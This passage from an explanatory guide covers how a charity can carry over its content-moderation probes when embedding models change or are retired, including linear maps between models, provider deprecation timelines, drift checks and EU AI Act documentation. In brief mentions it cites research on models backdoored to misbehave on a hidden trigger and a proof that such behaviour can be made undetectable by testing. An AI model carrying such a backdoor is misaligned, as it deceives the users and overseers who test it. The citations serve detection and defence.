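Direct reuse is much less promising when the two models have different bases. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* cites a 2024 Anthropic experiment with models trained to misbehave when their input contained a hidden trigger. Directions that detected the trigger in one model also worked in other models with the same base, but not in models with a different base.

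A linear map can bridge the gap if the charity has vectors from both models for the same texts:

1. Embed several thousand posts with the old model and the new one.
2. Find the matrix *M* and the constant vector *c* that minimize Σ‖M·x_new + c − x_old‖².
3. Convert each new post's vector with *M* and *c*, and apply the old probe to the result.

The converted score is

w·(M·x_new + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·x_new + (w·c + b),

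so the translated probe is an ordinary linear probe for the new model, with weights Mᵀw. In the two-dimensional example, *M* turns (*x*, *y*) into (*y*, −*x*), and the weights (1, 0) become (0, 1), as they should.

Fitting the map requires no labels. With ordinary least squares, the charity can skip the old vectors and fit the new vectors directly to the old probe's scores, which gives the same translated probe. As when fitting a probe, a good fit means little unless the charity uses many more posts than the new model has coordinates.

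While both the old and new models are running, the charity can easily collect pairs of vectors by embedding the same posts with each. Embedding 10,000 posts twice costs very little at OpenAI's prices. After the old model shuts down, the charity can use only texts whose old vectors or scores it saved.

A charity that still has its posts and labels can simply retrain its probe. A map is more useful to someone who relies on another party's probe and doesn't have its training data. It is also more useful to someone who deleted old posts for privacy and kept only their vectors. They can fit the map in the opposite direction, from the old model's vectors to the new model's, and convert what they stored.

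Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested maps that convert activations between smaller and larger models of the same family. They fitted a map in each direction and added a penalty that made the two maps roughly undo each other. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model worked about as well on converted activations from the 160-million-parameter model as a probe trained on the larger model itself.

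Steering vectors were less dependable than probes. Chen and colleagues took vectors that make Gemma 2 2B answer in another language and converted them for Gemma 2 9B. The converted vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few in between. Sadeghi and Becker likewise found that probes usually kept more of their performance than steering vectors did when both were mapped between unrelated model families.

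A map can't restore information that the source model has lost. Chen and colleagues measured this by running the first part of one model, converting its activations, and running the rest of the other model on them. Converting from GPT-2 medium to GPT-2 small gave a next-word prediction error 9% above the small model's own. In the opposite direction, the error was 11% above the medium model's and almost equal to the small model's (3.08 compared with 3.07), so finishing with the better model did not reduce the error below what the small model achieved alone.

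The charity should fit the map on its own posts, because a map that works for encyclopedia articles may be inaccurate for bitter jokes about an attack. A translated probe will probably repeat the old one's mistakes, because it learns to reproduce the old scores. A reward head needs extra checks, because a new base model may bring its own inherited values on questions the charity's labels don't cover.

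### Withdrawals so far

Cohere's *Retirement of Embed v2.0 and Aya Expanse / Vision 8B* announced that three embedding models, two English and one multilingual, would stop working on April 4, 2026. Requests that name them have failed since then. Cohere recommends its version 3 and version 4 models instead.

Google gave about six months' notice for text-embedding-004 but only one month for the older embedding-001. Choi announced both deadlines in July 2025, with support for text-embedding-004 to end on January 14, 2026. Google repeated that date in its change log on December 3 and shut the model down on schedule.

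Customers still had trouble finding out when the model would be retired. In the forum thread *What is the retirement date for text-embedding-004 model?*, a developer described an email with instructions to switch by the end of October 2025, a documentation page that listed no retirement date, and the announcement, which gave the date as January 2026. At least part of the confusion arose because Google offered the model through two services. As of May 2026, Google planned to keep it running on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, until April 1, 2027.

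A customer who missed the January shutdown may therefore still be able to collect paired vectors on Vertex AI. The customer should first check that the model there reproduces a few stored vectors. Google also blocks new access one month before a retirement date, so newcomers need to get access by the beginning of March.

In another thread, *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API* (2026), developers reported that their software had stopped working. One complained about having to recompute every embedding each time a model is withdrawn. A reply that appears to come from Google apologized and explained that the old models had been free, relied on an old architecture and weren't built to scale. Those are sensible reasons for a provider to withdraw a model, but customers had to do the work of switching.

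An OpenAI embedding model can also have a retirement date on one service but not another. Microsoft listed April 15, 2027, as the retirement date on Azure for text-embedding-3-small, text-embedding-3-large and the older text-embedding-ada-002. As of June 2026, it had named no replacement for any of them. OpenAI itself had not announced a shutdown of any embedding model as of November 18, 2026.

Earlier that year, OpenAI emailed customers a long list of models that it planned to retire in July and October, which mistakenly included text-embedding-3-small. The forum post *Deprecation notice* reproduces the list with a correction that this model is not being deprecated. One developer replied that OpenAI should acknowledge the mistake on its official page and give a year's notice for embedding models. A year's notice is reasonable because a customer may have to re-embed an archive, retrain every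 classifier and repeat every test.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. When OpenAI retires a base model, it retires customers' fine-tuned versions too. A charity that fine-tuned a reward model through the API would lose the trained weights but keep its volunteers' labels.

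A provider can also redirect requests instead of rejecting them. On September 18, 2026, Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 chat models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. According to Releasebot, Google deprecated two of them, 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, on November 2 and began sending requests for them to newer models on December 1. If the charity drafted its replies with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it might see no error, but a different model would be writing the drafts, and the charity's reward head would be scoring text unlike the examples it was trained on.

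### Checking for changes

Some providers let customers pin a version, or request a particular release of a model instead of whatever currently has that name. OpenAI does this for many chat models by putting a date in the name, as in gpt-4o-2024-08-06, but the name text-embedding-3-small has no date. Microsoft's schedule for Azure lists version numbers for embedding models, including two for text-embedding-ada-002.

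In *Has text-embedding-3-small changed?*, a developer reported quite different results for short English phrases between March 26 and March 29, 2026, and asked how to pin the model. The only answer was that the embedding models hadn't changed in quite some time and that the developer's own code might have. If the developer had stored the earlier vectors for a few dozen phrases, comparing them with new ones would have shown whether they had changed.

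The charity can set up such a test in an afternoon. It picks 200 posts, saves their exact text and vectors, and embeds them again every week with the same settings. The settings matter because some models return different vectors depending on the task. Google, for example, recommends adding a short task description to the text for gemini-embedding-2 and stresses using it consistently.

Small numerical differences can arise from the provider's hardware or software, so the charity also needs a tolerance. If the old and new vectors of a post both have length 1 and a cosine of *c*, the probe's score can change by at most

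‖w‖ · √(2 − 2c).

Suppose the probe's weight vector has length 10. A cosine of 0.9999 limits the change in log-odds to 0.14, which rarely matters. A cosine of 0.99 allows a change of 1.4, which multiplies the odds by up to 4. That could raise a post's chance of endorsing violence from 5% to 18%, above the 9% threshold from the earlier example.

If the vectors have changed, the charity should check whether the similarities between the 19,900 pairs of its 200 posts have changed too. If they haven't, the provider has only rotated the embedding space, and retraining will restore the old scores. If they have, the new model represents the relationships between the posts differently, and the charity should repeat its tests on unfamiliar platforms, wording and dialects.

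Volunteers should also read some of the posts on which the old and new probes disagree, because two probes can have the same AUROC and make different mistakes. If the old probe missed sarcasm and the new one flags harmless posts in one dialect, the charity's policy has changed without anyone deciding it should.

Testing a model on fixed inputs can show only that it hasn't changed on those inputs. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a provider can give a model hidden behavior that no practical amount of testing will find.

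### Documentation under the EU AI Act

A customer in the European Union may have a right to some information that tests can't supply. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep up-to-date documentation for anyone who intends to build the models into an AI system. The documentation must give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, though providers can still protect their trade secrets.

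Annex XII of the Act sets out the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, its release date, its architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. These details could help the charity judge whether a model has seen recent slang or text in a particular dialect. The list does not require advance notice of a withdrawal or a statement that new vectors are compatible with old ones.

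The rules on general-purpose models may not cover embedding models. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 give two signs that a model is general-purpose: its training took more than 10²³ computing operations, and it can generate text, speech, images or video. An embedding model outputs only vectors, so it lacks the second sign. The charity could probably expect documentation for the chat model that drafts its replies, but it may have to ask in its contract for similar documentation of its embedding model and for notice of any change.

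The Act also exempts open models from this duty if the provider publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model under a free and open-source license. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk. Users of an exempt model may get less documentation, but they can examine the model themselves.

### Hosted vectors or a copy of the weights

Most of these problems are easier to manage if the charity has its own copy of the weights.

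| | Hosted vectors | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| End of service | The provider or host sets the date | The charity's copy keeps working |
| Unannounced changes | Detectable only on test inputs | A checksum reveals any change to the file |
| Map to a new model | Needs vectors saved before the shutdown | The charity can fit one at any time |
| Running the model | A small fee per text | The charity needs hardware and technical staff |

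A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. The charity should also save the software that splits text into pieces and prepares it for the model, since a change in that software can alter the vectors even if the weights stay the same.

If the charity rents an open model from a host, it doesn't get the same security unless it also downloads the weights. Microsoft scheduled its hosted Llama 3.1 8B to shut down on June 13, 2026. Customers who depended on that service had to move, but anyone with the weights could keep running the model elsewhere and reuse the same probes and steering vectors.

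An old copy slowly becomes less useful as language changes, so the charity will eventually want a newer model anyway. With its own copy of the old model, it can run both for several months, compare their decisions on the same posts, and switch once the new probe passes its tests.
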